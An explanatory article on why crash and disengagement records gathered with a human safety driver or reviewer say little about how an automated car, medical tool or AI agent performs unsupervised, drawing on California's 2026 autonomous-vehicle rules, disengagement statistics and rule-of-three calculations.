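# Why safety evidence gathered with a human backup misleads once the backup is removed

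## How are automated systems tested with a human standing by?

Companies that build self-driving cars, medical software or AI agents usually test them first with a person standing by who can step in. If the trial goes well, someone has to decide whether that person can leave. The main evidence for that decision is the supervised record, the log of crashes, errors and successes from the trial. Because the machine and the person produced that record together, it is unclear how well it predicts the machine's performance in unsupervised operation, when nobody can correct it in the moment.

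Self-driving cars are the easiest place to see how this works, because California has written the whole sequence into its regulations, mileage figures included.

### Driving that someone has to watch, and driving that nobody has to

An automated driving system is hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, at least on some roads and in some conditions. Under *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the testing rules of California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the task includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, recognising and responding to whatever is on it, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. The roads and conditions engineers designed the system for are its operational design domain, which might be mapped city streets in dry weather or a single stretch of motorway.

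Driver assistance is different, though it can look identical from the passenger seat. Many ordinary cars can hold a lane and keep their distance from the car in front, but the driver has to watch the whole time because the system may fail without warning. California's old definition of an autonomous vehicle, which still appears in the marked-up copy of California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, explicitly excluded such cars by leaving out any system that cannot drive "without the active physical control or monitoring of a human". The 2026 text keeps the same test but states it positively, defining an autonomous vehicle as one that can operate without that control or monitoring.

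SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and California's rules cover levels 3 to 5. At level 3 the system drives, but someone in the driver's seat must be ready to take over on request. California's DMV grants driverless testing permits only for levels 4 and 5, where the system has to bring the car to a safe stop by itself when it cannot keep driving.

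Testing blurs the distinction because an automated driving system under test also has a person monitoring it. The California DMV still classifies the car as autonomous if the company designed it "with the goal of" operating at level 3 or above. The classification is therefore based on what the company intends the car to do, and testing has to establish whether the car can do it without that person.

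The person standing by is the safety driver, who is trained to sit in the driver's seat of a test vehicle, monitor the system and take over when needed. (California's term is "autonomous vehicle test driver".) According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the agency's 2026 rules, the driver has to keep track of the car's surroundings, how the steering and brakes are responding, and how the automated driving system is handling the situation, and must be able to take over immediately.

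A disengagement is a switch from automated to human driving, started by the system or the person. It may happen because the system malfunctioned, the driver was being careful, or the day's testing was over. The DMV gave this mix of causes as a reason for dropping disengagement reports in 2026.

### California's three phases

Companies usually test automated vehicles with a human at the wheel, then without one, before putting them into public service. Under the rules California approved on 28 April 2026, a company must test with a safety driver and then without a driver before it can apply for commercial deployment, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Each phase requires 50,000 test miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

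The regulations themselves bear these figures out for vehicles that will end up driverless:

| Vehicle | Miles with a safety driver, before driverless testing | Driverless test miles, before public service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Low-speed (tops out between 20 and 25 mph) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Heavy goods (10,001 lb and up) | 500,000, at least 100,000 of them in California | 500,000, at least 100,000 of them in California |

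According to lawyers at Covington, writing on Inside Global Tech, the total test mileage required before driverless service is 100,000 miles for light vehicles and a million for heavy ones. They add that robotaxi companies face separate requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

The "each phase" rule does not apply to a light vehicle that will keep a driver in public service. For such a vehicle, the California DMV's clean text of Article 3.8 requires 50,000 miles with a driver but does not require any driverless miles. The miles must also cover the whole operational design domain, so a company cannot log them all on one easy road and then apply for the entire city.

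A company may need safety drivers again after it starts driverless testing. To extend that testing to a new area, a new type of road, different hours, or speeds more than 15 mph higher, it must first run another 25,000 miles with a safety driver (250,000 for heavy vehicles). The DMV can also order a driver back into the car if it decides the company's testing has become too risky.

In its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), the California DMV explains that it took the 50,000-mile figure from the testing data of companies that had already received driverless permits. The 500,000-mile figure for heavy vehicles comes from the fleet mileage of companies testing in other jurisdictions, and fits the longer routes and higher speeds of that work. Both figures come from past practice, not from a calculation of how many miles it would take to expose a dangerous system. The DMV does describe them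 as minimums and commits to judging each application as a whole.

The rest of the application matters more than the mileage. A company applying to test without a driver must report its autonomous miles, the past year's system failures and their causes, its crashes, and its hard-braking events. It must also describe its safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe for the stated use. Most of the operational data comes from miles with a safety driver aboard, because California has not yet allowed the company to test without one.

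The DMV says that the supervised data is meant to support the company's claim that the vehicle can operate safely without a safety driver. In the same document, the agency justifies stricter reporting on driver training by calling safety drivers "critical to ensuring safe operation" during this phase of testing. Both statements are reasonable, but if the drivers were critical to safe operation, they were partly responsible for it, and it is hard to tell how much of that safety will remain without them.

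California's second phase partly addresses this problem. By the time a driverless car carries paying passengers, the company has logged at least 50,000 miles with nobody in the driver's seat, which is relevant but limited evidence. But the safety case for the first driverless mile on a public road rests largely on tests with a driver present. Most test miles are also supervised. CollisionWeek's *California Reported Total Autonomous Test Vehicle Mileage Down by Half* (2025) gives the DMV's totals for the year to November 2024 as 3,945,171 test miles with a safety driver and 552,895 without, or about seven to one.

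### The learner and the instructor

A learner driver might have thirty lessons without crashing in a car where the instructor also has a brake pedal. Nobody would conclude from this that the learner is ready to drive alone.

Suppose two learner drivers have each had thirty lessons without a crash. The first has driven well from the start and the instructor has never had to brake, while the second would have run six red lights if the instructor had not braked each time. You could not tell them apart by their crash counts alone.

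A log of every time the instructor braked would help only somewhat. It would include times when the instructor was nervous and the learner was about to brake anyway. It would also leave out mistakes that the instructor didn't see and that caused no harm because the road happened to be empty.

The lessons still provide some evidence, mostly when they go badly. If the instructor has to grab the wheel twice an hour, the learner is clearly not ready. A bad supervised record is therefore a good reason to keep the human, but a clean one is a much weaker reason to remove them, because it can result from either the learner's skill or the instructor's.

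Medical AI and AI agents follow the same progression. A hospital may start by having a radiologist check every scan the software reads, and later consider letting the software clear normal-looking scans by itself. An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions with tools, such as running commands or sending messages, over many steps. Its user may begin by approving each action before it runs, get tired of this after a few hundred approvals in which nothing went wrong, and let the agent act without asking. In both cases, people justify reducing human review by pointing out that the system did well under it.

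### What the person in the seat is doing

The human backup does at least three different jobs, and each spoils the record in its own way.

The safety driver's most obvious effect is to prevent harm. A hazardous failure is a system error that would cause harm if nobody intervened, and the catch rate is the share of hazardous failures that the human backup stops in time. On a supervised drive, a hazardous failure causes harm only if the driver misses it too. One would therefore expect a clean crash record from a very good system with a bored driver, but also, for quite a while, from a mediocre system with an excellent driver. Once the driver is removed, the mediocre system starts to crash, while the very good one performs much as before.

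The driver also ends the test by intervening, and tends to do so just when the test becomes informative. Suppose the car is approaching a cyclist without slowing down, and the driver brakes. The system may have been half a second from braking by itself, or it may not have detected the cyclist at all. Anyone judging the system most needs to tell these two possibilities apart, but because the driver braked, nobody sees what the system would have done.

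Even if the company logged every intervention perfectly, it would not know what the system would have done had the driver not taken over. This problem is separate from that of prevented crashes, and it gets worse as the driver gets better. A conscientious driver takes over early, while it is still unclear whether anything is wrong. That is what a safety driver should do on a public road, but it leaves the company with many dangerous situations whose outcomes without the driver are unknown.

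A person in the car can also do work that nobody records, such as reading a police officer's hand signals, pulling out of the way of a fire engine, reassuring a passenger, or swapping insurance details after a scrape. They may not think of these tasks as part of the test, and a crash log doesn't cover most of them.

Just by being in the car, a safety driver covers much of what the California DMV requires companies to arrange when they test without one. The company needs a communication link to the car that it monitors continuously, and a way to pass on the owner's details after a collision. Since July 2026, companies applying to test light driverless vehicles have also had to certify that they have an emergency telephone line, answered within 30 seconds by staff who know the vehicle's situation. Someone must be able to remotely immobilise the car, let an emergency official move it, or make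 it move as the official directs. The company also has to publish instructions for first responders on how to approach the car, switch off its power, get the passengers out and clear it from the road.

When the driver's seat is empty, people elsewhere may do some of the work. In remote assistance, a distant person sends the vehicle advice or confirmation while the system keeps driving. In remote driving, the distant person steers, brakes and accelerates. Either way, the help comes over a data link from someone who was not watching the road a moment earlier. California's mileage rule does not require companies to use this help during the supervised miles, so a company can reach 50,000 miles with the person in the seat handling every awkward situation.

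Records of supervised tests cannot include immobilisations, in which a driverless vehicle stops where it should not and cannot continue without help. The California DMV applies the term only to vehicles operating without a driver. If a test car stops in the middle of a junction with a safety driver aboard, the driver takes the wheel and drives off. The company may log a system failure or a disengagement, but the car does not block the junction and hold up traffic until someone comes to move it.

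## What did California's disengagement reports count?

From 2014 to 2026, companies testing self-driving cars in California had to tell the state how often their cars went back to human control. Their yearly disengagement reports were the closest thing the public had to a record of how often backup drivers stepped in. But the rule covered only some takeovers, and each company had considerable discretion over which ones counted.

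### The takeovers the law covered

The old rule, section 227.50 of the California Code of Regulations (*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*), counted only some switches to manual driving as disengagements. In a car with a safety driver, a switch counted if it followed a detected failure of the technology, or if safe operation required the driver to "take immediate manual control of the vehicle". In a driverless car, the rule counted each time someone had to deactivate the technology to protect the car, its occupants or the public.

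Some cases are clear. If a laser sensor fails and the system returns control to the driver, the company has to report it because a failure was detected. If the car drifts towards a parked lorry and the driver grabs the wheel, the company has to report that too, because safety required the driver to take over. It doesn't have to report a driver switching to manual to park at the depot at the end of a shift.

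A takeover is harder to classify when the driver brakes for a cyclist before the car has started to slow, because nobody saw whether safe operation required it. The driver had to guess in half a second, but the company could decide later, using the sensor logs and perhaps a simulation. If it concluded that the car would have stopped in time, it could reasonably argue for leaving the takeover out of the published report, and readers would never know about it.

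In its final statement of reasons, the California DMV writes that section 227.50 required companies to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including routine and precautionary ones, but the section doesn't say that. In April 2025, the DMV had proposed making companies report nearly all disengagements, including those that a company later judged unnecessary based on simulation. That clause makes most sense if the old wording let companies leave such takeovers out. Some companies may well have reported them anyway, in which case the totals combine counts based on broad and narrow readings of the rule.

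For each disengagement, the company had to report the type of road, whether a driver was aboard, the cause in plain language, and whether the technology, the safety driver, a remote operator or a passenger started it. It also had to list each car's autonomous miles by month. Section 227.50 did not require the company to report how bad the outcome would have been without the takeover.

### Needless takeovers and unnoticed dangers

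When the system starts a disengagement, it has at least detected that something is wrong, but when the driver starts one, we know only that the driver became worried. The system may not have detected a problem at all. A low count of system-initiated disengagements is therefore ambiguous, because the car may rarely get into trouble or may be bad at detecting it.

Safety drivers make the same two kinds of mistake as the driving instructor. They sometimes take over needlessly (a false positive), which raises the disengagement count, and sometimes fail to notice a danger (a false negative), which lowers it. The total can therefore be higher or lower than the number of dangerous errors.

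Outsiders can rarely separate these cases in the California data because the software is proprietary. A team at the Technical University of Munich was able to separate them for its own test van, which ran on Autoware, an open-source driving system. *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests of a Prototypical Open-Source Level 4 Autonomous* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026) describes 26 rides over four days on a suburban route with city streets, country roads and a stretch of highway. People took over 30 times in 236 km of autonomous driving, or about once every 8 km (5 miles). An annotator then reviewed recordings of the moments leading up to each takeover and assigned it a cause and a severity level.

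Twelve of the 30 disengagements came from perception errors. In eight of these the software lost track of an object that was still there, and in four it misread a traffic light. One of the lost objects was a bus directly ahead, which the van began to accelerate into. Eight disengagements came from planning. In six of these the van got stuck behind stationary vehicles, and in two other traffic hid a vehicle until it was too late. Three were hardware faults, two of which cut off control while the van was steering and nearly sent it off the edge of the road. In one, the van's estimate of its position drifted by about two metres on the highway.

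The remaining six takeovers were unnecessary. The van was driving safely and legally, and the annotator judged that it would have handled the situation. Five of the six happened as the van approached an object it had already detected, and the sixth happened at a traffic-light stop line. The driver was understandably nervous, because the van often lost track of objects and the driver couldn't tell from the seat which ones the software was still tracking.

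A fifth is a lot of false positives, but it comes from a small sample from one van on one route, and Seegert and colleagues acknowledge that their severity labels are subjective. Their method also can't find false negatives, because it examines only the takeovers that happened. People started all 30 takeovers because the software could not detect when it was beyond its own limits, so if the team had relied on the software to detect failures, it would have recorded none.

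Larger studies have sorted the California reports in similar ways, by software module or into technological, environmental and human causes. Seegert and colleagues review this work and find that its shares of perception and planning problems roughly match their own. They also note the usual complaints about the DMV data, that companies report inconsistently and that the definition of a disengagement is ambiguous.

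### What the yearly figures could tell you

The 2019 figures show how people used the reports and why the companies disliked them. *California dmv self driving car disengagement report data*, on thevergetoday.pages.dev, is apparently a copy of a 2020 article from The Verge and gives these rates for three developers. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Company | Autonomous miles in California, 2019 | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Implied disengagements |
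| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | 1.45 million | 0.076 | about 110 |
| Cruise | 831,040 | 0.082 | about 68 |
| Aurora | 13,429 | 10.6 | about 142 |

Waymo said that disengagement counts do "not provide relevant insights" into its technology, Cruise called their value as a sign of commercial readiness "a myth", and Aurora called the measure "misguided".

The companies had a point about the first two rows. With counts this small, the gap between Waymo and Cruise could easily be due to chance. If disengagements occur independently at a steady rate, the standard error on the difference is about 0.012 per 1,000 miles, twice the difference. So even if both companies had counted the same way, you couldn't tell from these figures which was better.

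Aurora reported more disengagements than Waymo in less than a hundredth of the distance. Chance can't explain that gap, but the rate alone doesn't show the cause. Aurora's software may have been much less mature, its drivers more cautious, its roads harder, or its reading of section 227.50 broader.

The last full set of reports before the rule changed came out in February 2026. Test cars drove more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). In the same release, the DMV warns that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". They left out simulation, private roads, testing in other states, and any system below level 3. They also left out everything a company did under a deployment permit, so the disengagement data stopped when a car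 went from testing into public service.

### How to get a better number without a better car

Suppose two companies run identical cars over identical roads for 100,000 miles, and each meets 20 worrying situations, 5 of which the software would get wrong. The first company tells its drivers to take over whenever they have a doubt. They take over all 20 times without a crash, and if the company reports every takeover, its rate is 0.2 disengagements per 1,000 miles. The second company tells its drivers to wait until they are sure. The software handles 15 of the situations and the drivers take over in four, but in the last one the driver waits too long and the car crashes before anyone disengages the software. The second company reports 0.04 disengagements per 1,000 miles, a rate five times better than the first company's, even though it had the only crash.

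The second company would struggle to cut out the needless takeovers while keeping the necessary ones. A driver who no longer knows what the software is tracking can only avoid needless takeovers by waiting longer, and will then also wait longer when the car really has failed. Seegert and colleagues recommend showing the driver how confident the system is, which might help as long as that confidence is accurate.

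A company can also lower its reported rate by choosing easy roads, which puts nobody at risk. Say a car needs 1 takeover per 1,000 miles downtown and 0.05 on quiet suburban streets. With that same car, a company that drives 90% of its miles downtown and the rest in the suburbs will report about 0.9 takeovers per 1,000 miles, while one that drives 90% in the suburbs and the rest downtown will report about 0.15. Section 227.50 required companies to report the type of road for each disengagement but not for each mile, so readers couldn't correct for this. For this reason, San Francisco's county transportation authority asked for mileage by area, type of road and time of day in its *San Francisco County Transportation Authority Feedback on Proposed Regulations* (2025).

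Companies had an incentive to tell their drivers to hold off on taking control, though none of this proves that any did. The DMV's April 2025 draft would have strengthened that incentive by using the reports to summarise a company's testing when it applied to go driverless.

### The 2026 replacement

The DMV first tried to fix the definition by widening it. The April 2025 draft called for monthly reports of all disengagements, including any that the driver simply thought "appropriate", with exceptions for planned tests and for reaching the edge of the car's permitted area. San Francisco's transport agency had welcomed the move to monthly reporting in an earlier draft, along with its extension to cars in public service (SFMTA, 2024). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), which represents carmakers, had questioned whether disengagements were a valid way to assess safety at all.

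By December 2025 the DMV had dropped the disengagement reports from its draft rules. It agreed with the companies that disengagements had the weakest link to safety of the measures it was considering, because they are so often routine or discretionary. The final rules, in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, replace the reports with three counts, which companies must start reporting 120 days after the rules take effect.

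For test cars with a safety driver, a company must report each takeover made in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction that prevents the automated driving system from reliably doing its part of the driving. For driverless test cars, it must report immobilisations, how long each lasted, and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks. For both, it must report hard braking by the system on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Braking counts as hard if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), at more than 5 metres per second squared, for at least half a second.

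The Munich takeovers show what changes in the first of these counts. Neither rule applied to the Munich van, so the entries below are interpretations of the two rules, which a company's lawyers might read differently.

| What happened | Old rule | New system-failure rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The software loses its connection to the vehicle while steering | Counts, as a detected failure | Counts, as a malfunction |
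| A bus hides an oncoming car until it is too late for the van to react | Counts, because safety required a takeover | Unclear, because the software lacked the ability to anticipate hidden cars and nothing broke |
| The software reads a red light as green | Probably counts | Probably counts, if a misreading is a malfunction |
| The van stops behind parked cars and can't work out how to pass | Unclear, because it has stopped safely | Unclear, because it can't continue but nothing broke |
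| The driver brakes although the van is coping | Depends on whether the company thinks safety required it | Does not count |

The bus case is the worrying one because it was among the more dangerous events on the route and the old rule plainly covered it, but under the new rule a company could argue that every component worked as designed. The DMV could answer that the definition includes situations where the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited", but the company decides first what to report. San Francisco's transport agency saw the problem before the rules became final. In SFMTA's *Revised Proposed Amendments to the California Code of Regulations* (2025), it called the new term "entirely subjective" and perhaps worse than the old one, though it did not necessarily oppose the switch.

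So the new count still depends on the safety driver's judgement, and now also on the company's diagnosis. A failure appears in the reports only if the driver took over because of it. If the driver misses it and nothing happens, it is left out, as before. If the driver takes over because of a real problem, the company must decide whether the cause was a malfunction.

The new rule is better in one respect, because it requires companies to report system failures even when their simulations predict that the car would not have crashed. The DMV can also ask for sensor data from the 30 seconds before a failure, which lets it check the company's diagnosis, at least for the events that the company has reported.

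Hard braking needs the least judgement to count, because instruments measure it, but it is an ambiguous measure of safety. As SFMTA points out, a hard stop may be an excellent response to a child running out, or the result of driving too fast past a place where children might be. A cautious safety driver can also lower the count by braking early, which takes the car out of autonomous mode before the system can brake hard.

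The speed limit creates a bigger gap. The DMV chose it because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads, and because it wanted to avoid reports of harmless stops. But San Francisco, where companies have done more automated driving than anywhere else in the state, has almost no roads other than freeways with limits of 35 mph or more. The agency expected that the city would probably produce no braking reports, although cars can kill pedestrians at lower speeds. It asked the DMV to include, at a minimum, any braking that involved a possible encounter with a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user, but the final rule has no such provision.

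### The case for keeping the old reports

The disengagement reports were flawed but still worth having, because there was little other data. The 2020 article called them the "only scrap of transparency" that the press tended to get on robotaxi progress. Researchers used them for a decade to study what goes wrong in automated driving, and the plain-language descriptions of causes were probably more useful than the rates. The DMV wrote in April 2025 that the reports pointed to challenges its staff could raise with companies.

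SFCTA wanted the minimum safety measures to keep including disengagement rates, along with rates of collisions, injuries, deaths and immobilisations, and asked the DMV to publish everything companies reported. In its December letter, the city's transport agency also listed a move away from the DMV's tradition of open data among the issues it had no time to address fully. The final rules let companies redact what they consider confidential, and provide only that the redacted version "may be subject to disclosure" under the state's public records law.

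The disengagement rate may do more harm than having no number, because it looks like a safety score and a company can improve it by making its drivers slower to take over. That is a good argument against publishing league tables or tying permits to the rate, but a weaker one for ending the collection of disengagement reports. A takeover with no malfunction behind it can be a false alarm, like the six in Munich, or a case like the hidden car, and someone outside the company can check which it was only if the company has to report it.

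## What does a supervised crash record say about the system alone?

Even a perfect count of a test fleet's crashes would reflect how the cars and their safety drivers perform together. Simple algebra shows how much uncertainty this leaves about how the cars would perform alone.

### Two unknowns and one measurement

Call the rate of hazardous failures per mile f and the driver's catch rate c, so that a share 1 − c of the failures end in harm. To keep the sums simple, treat all harm as crashes. Then:

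crash rate with the driver = f × (1 − c)

crash rate without the driver = f

Suppose a self-driving car has one hazardous failure every 10,000 miles and its backup driver catches 99 out of 100. The car would crash about once every million miles with the driver and about once every 10,000 miles without one.

*Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) describes the same multiplication in words, saying that the observed failure rate includes the system's failure rate times the rate at which the supervisor fails to deal with its failures. Software engineers have a similar problem when one program does the work and another, called a checker, looks for its mistakes. *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) works out the mathematics for such pairs, which also applies to supervised driving if the safety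 driver is treated as the checker.

A crash record measures only the product of f and 1 − c. These four cars would all have the same record:

| Share of failures the driver catches | Hazardous failures per million miles | Crashes per million miles with the driver | Crashes per million miles without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 99% | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

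Driving more supervised miles won't tell these cars apart. It only measures the third column more precisely.

The third column gives the right number for a car that will always have someone supervising it. Tesla sells a system of this kind as FSD (Supervised), and *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that a credible safety case for it has to evaluate the human and the automation together. The number becomes misleading when someone uses it as evidence about the last column.

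### A million miles without a crash

A record with no crashes puts only an upper bound on the crash rate. If the chance of a crash in any one mile is p, the chance of driving n miles without a crash is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p × n is about 3. So after n miles with no crashes, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the same rule to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations without a death. If a surgeon has done 100 operations and nobody has died, the true death rate could still be as high as 3%. This is a 95% bound, which means that if the true rate were above 3%, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no deaths in 100 operations.

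*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing drug trials, says that when a trial reports no harm, reviewers should ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for it. In a supervised driving test, the safety driver prevents most of the harm the system would cause alone, so the crash record doesn't include it.

After a million supervised miles without a crash, the rule of three puts the upper bound for the car and driver together at 3 crashes per million miles. To get the bound for the car alone, divide by the share of failures the driver misses:

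| Share of failures the driver catches | Upper bound for the car alone, per million miles | Equivalent to one crash every |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 30 | 33,000 miles |
| 99% | 300 | 3,300 miles |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 330 miles |

The more crashes a safety driver prevents, the weaker the supervised crash record is as evidence about the car alone. If the driver prevents a fraction c of the crashes the car would otherwise have, n supervised miles are worth only n × (1 − c) driverless miles for estimating f, the car's crash rate without a driver, because both give the same expected number of crashes. With a driver who prevents 99%, a million supervised miles are worth 10,000 driverless miles. If all of California's safety drivers did as well, the 3.9 million supervised test miles in the year to November 2024 would be worth about 39,000 driverless miles, far fewer than the roughly 553,000 driverless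 test miles companies drove that year.

The state's 50,000-mile minimum for light vehicles looks small on this measure. Even if the car completed those miles without a crash, at a 99% catch rate it could still crash about once every 170 miles on its own. If it then drove 50,000 miles without a driver and without a crash, the bound would improve to about one crash every 17,000 miles, and calculating it would not require guessing c.

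These bounds are the worst rates the crash record cannot rule out, so they are poor forecasts. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* advises being candid rather than conservative, and warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions. A car that failed dangerously every 170 miles would have forced its driver to take over about 300 times in 50,000 miles, and the company would certainly have noticed, even though the crash record alone would not have revealed the problem.

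### The crashes change too

So far c has been a single number, but drivers catch some failures much more easily than others. If the car fails to slow for a queue of stopped traffic, the driver can see the queue from far away and has several seconds to brake. If the car swerves towards the next lane, the driver may have less than a second to react.

Suppose that in every million miles the car misses 90 traffic queues and makes 10 dangerous swerves. The driver prevents a crash in 99.9% of the missed queues and 90% of the swerves. With the driver aboard, missed queues cause 0.09 crashes and swerves cause 1, for a total of 1.09, so swerves cause about 92% of the crashes in the record. Without the driver, all 100 errors lead to crashes, and missed queues cause 90% of them.

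An engineer who studied the supervised crashes would therefore work on the swerves. Here is what would happen to the crash rate after that and some other software changes, if the driver's skill at each kind of failure stayed the same:

| Software | Missed queues per million miles | Swerves per million miles | Crashes with the driver | Crashes without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 90 | 10 | 1.09 | 100 |
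| All swerves fixed | 90 | 0 | 0.09 | 90 |
| All missed queues fixed | 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Swerves halved, missed queues doubled | 180 | 5 | 0.68 | 185 |
| Missed queues fixed, five new swerves | 0 | 15 | 1.50 | 15 |

Fixing the swerves cuts supervised crashes by 92% but makes the car alone only 10% safer. Fixing the missed queues barely changes the supervised record but removes nine-tenths of the crashes the car would have alone. The update in the fourth row makes the car alone almost twice as dangerous, but a company that relied on its supervised crash record would see it as progress because that record improves by more than a third.

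The last row illustrates a result that Popov and Strigini derived for checkers. Improving the main program can make the program and checker worse as a pair if the programmers fix bugs that the checker used to catch and introduce others that it misses. They conclude that a checker's catch rate is meaningful only for a specified program. Similarly, a safety driver's catch rate of 99% applies only to the failures that a particular version of the software produces on particular roads.

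This makes c hard to measure, even for a company that stages failures on a test track. Suppose it stages equal numbers of missed queues and swerves, and its drivers catch about 95% overall. It divides its supervised crash rate of 1.09 by the roughly 5% they miss and concludes that the car alone would crash about 22 times per million miles. The true figure is 100, because real failures were mostly missed queues and the drivers were much better at catching those.

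Popov and Strigini argue that results from experiments that plant artificial faults in software carry over to real faults when the two occur in the same proportions. This can happen when researchers expose a computer to a stronger dose of the radiation it will meet in service. There is little reason to expect it with design faults, because nobody knows the proportions of the bugs that remain. Testing with a safety driver is more like the design-fault case, since a company that already knew the proportions of its car's remaining failures would have much less need of the test.

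### What the takeovers add

A log of takeovers helps a great deal, because it includes the failures that the driver caught. Let s be the share of takeovers that were necessary, meaning that the car would have crashed without them. Then:

f = (crashes the system caused + s × takeovers) ÷ miles

Suppose the drivers of the car with a million supervised miles and no crashes took control 300 times. If every takeover was necessary, the car alone would have crashed about once every 3,300 miles; if one in ten was, about once every 33,000 miles. If none was, the car has in effect driven a million miles without a hazardous failure, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 such failures per million miles.

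The takeover count alone therefore leaves a hundredfold range, and the company has to know s to narrow it. But the count does set an upper limit on the number of failures the drivers caught. If they had taken over only 20 times, they could have caught at most 20 failures in those miles, whatever s was. This limit holds only if the log includes every takeover, so it doesn't apply to California's old disengagement reports.

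"Necessary" must also be defined strictly, to mean that the takeover prevented a crash. Of the 30 takeovers in the Munich field test, 6 were needless, and in another 6 the van was stuck behind stationary vehicles and not about to hit anything. That leaves at most 18 that prevented a crash, so s was at most 60%, not the 80% we get by excluding only the needless takeovers. It was probably lower still, because the van might have corrected some of its errors in time.

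An error in s directly affects the crash estimate for the car alone. If a company believes 1% of its takeovers were necessary when the truth is 5%, it will expect about a fifth of the crashes that will actually occur. The usual way to estimate s is to replay each takeover in a simulator, but then the company has to show that the simulator is accurate.

Some dangerous errors don't appear in either count. If the car fails to detect a cyclist who turns off before the car gets close, the driver may not notice the error. The formula still works if the car stays on the same roads, because such lucky outcomes will be just as common after the driver leaves. But it will be wrong if the company also moves the car to a busier area, where fewer cyclists turn off in time.

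### When the driver causes the crash

Safety drivers also cause crashes, which should stop once the drivers are removed. In October 2018, a Waymo test car was driving itself at about 21 mph along El Camino Real in Mountain View, California. According to Waymo's (2018) collision report, a car in the lane to its left began moving over to avoid a lorry blocking two lanes. The test driver took control "out of an abundance of caution" and steered towards the lane on the right. A motorcyclist had just entered that lane to overtake, and the two vehicles collided. The motorcyclist reported injuries.

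Waymo wrote in *the very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) that its system had been tracking the motorcycle while the driver concentrated on the car ahead. In Waymo's simulation, the system slowed down and moved slightly within its lane, which would have avoided the collision. Waymo was judging its own system, but the account is plausible, and a sudden takeover could be more dangerous than what the car was about to do.

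If the driver causes h crashes per mile, the supervised crash rate becomes f(1 − c) + h. Removing the driver adds the f × c crashes per mile the driver was preventing and removes the h the driver was causing, so the car becomes safer if h is larger than f × c. For example, suppose the car has 2 hazardous failures per million miles, and the driver catches 90% of them but causes 3 crashes over the same distance. The supervised car has 3.2 crashes per million miles and the driverless one has 2.

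A supervised record can also make a car look worse than it is. This is most likely with a very good car, because the driver has few failures to catch but can still make mistakes. But you need f to tell whether a car is that good, and you can't work out f from the total number of supervised crashes.

Sorting crashes by who was in control only partly solves the problem. Waymo recorded the motorcycle crash as happening in conventional mode, so a count of autonomous-mode crashes would exclude it, which seems fair if the driver caused it. But if a car steers into danger and the driver grabs the wheel half a second too late, the driver is in control at impact, and the autonomous-mode count would exclude that crash too, even though the system caused it.

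### Why deaths take 275 million miles

Even without a safety driver, measuring the rate of very rare events takes an enormous amount of driving. In 2013, 32,719 people died on roads in the United States, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated that an automated car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

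The rule of three applies again here, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, less than half a percent of the total. All the companies testing in California in the year to November 2025 drove a little over 9 million miles. Together, they would need about 30 years at that pace, even if they all used the same car.

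The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars were exactly as deadly as human drivers, measuring their fatality rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. The same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive that far.

The benchmark is also fairly lenient. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* points out that the average for human drivers includes the bad and the drunk ones. Showing that the car matches a sober, attentive driver would take even more miles.

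Kalra and Paddock note that developers almost always tested with a trained operator at the wheel, but their calculation treats the car as fully autonomous, with no allowance for failures the operator catches. If the operator catches 90% of the failures that would have killed someone, the required distance rises from 275 million miles to 2.75 billion. At 99%, it rises to 27.5 billion, which would take the hundred cars about 1,250 years.

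Less severe outcomes are much easier to measure. Reported injuries happen about 70 times as often as deaths, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a system matches human drivers. A driverless fleet can feasibly drive that far. But if a backup driver catches 99% of the system's failures, the requirement rises to 390 million miles, and the supervised record is again too short to be much use.

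### Counting what engineers knew beforehand

Engineers have some evidence about a car's safety before it goes on the road. They have tested it in simulation, and they may have built in a simple emergency-stop system that they can verify by conventional methods. Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves this evidence out. Bayesian statistics includes it by starting from a prior, a set of beliefs about the crash rate before the road test, and updating it with the results.

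The method normally needs a complete prior, with a probability for every possible crash rate. But no engineer has beliefs that detailed, so the usual practice is to pick a convenient mathematical curve. That does little harm when there are plenty of data, but when a test has produced no deaths, the answer depends heavily on the curve.

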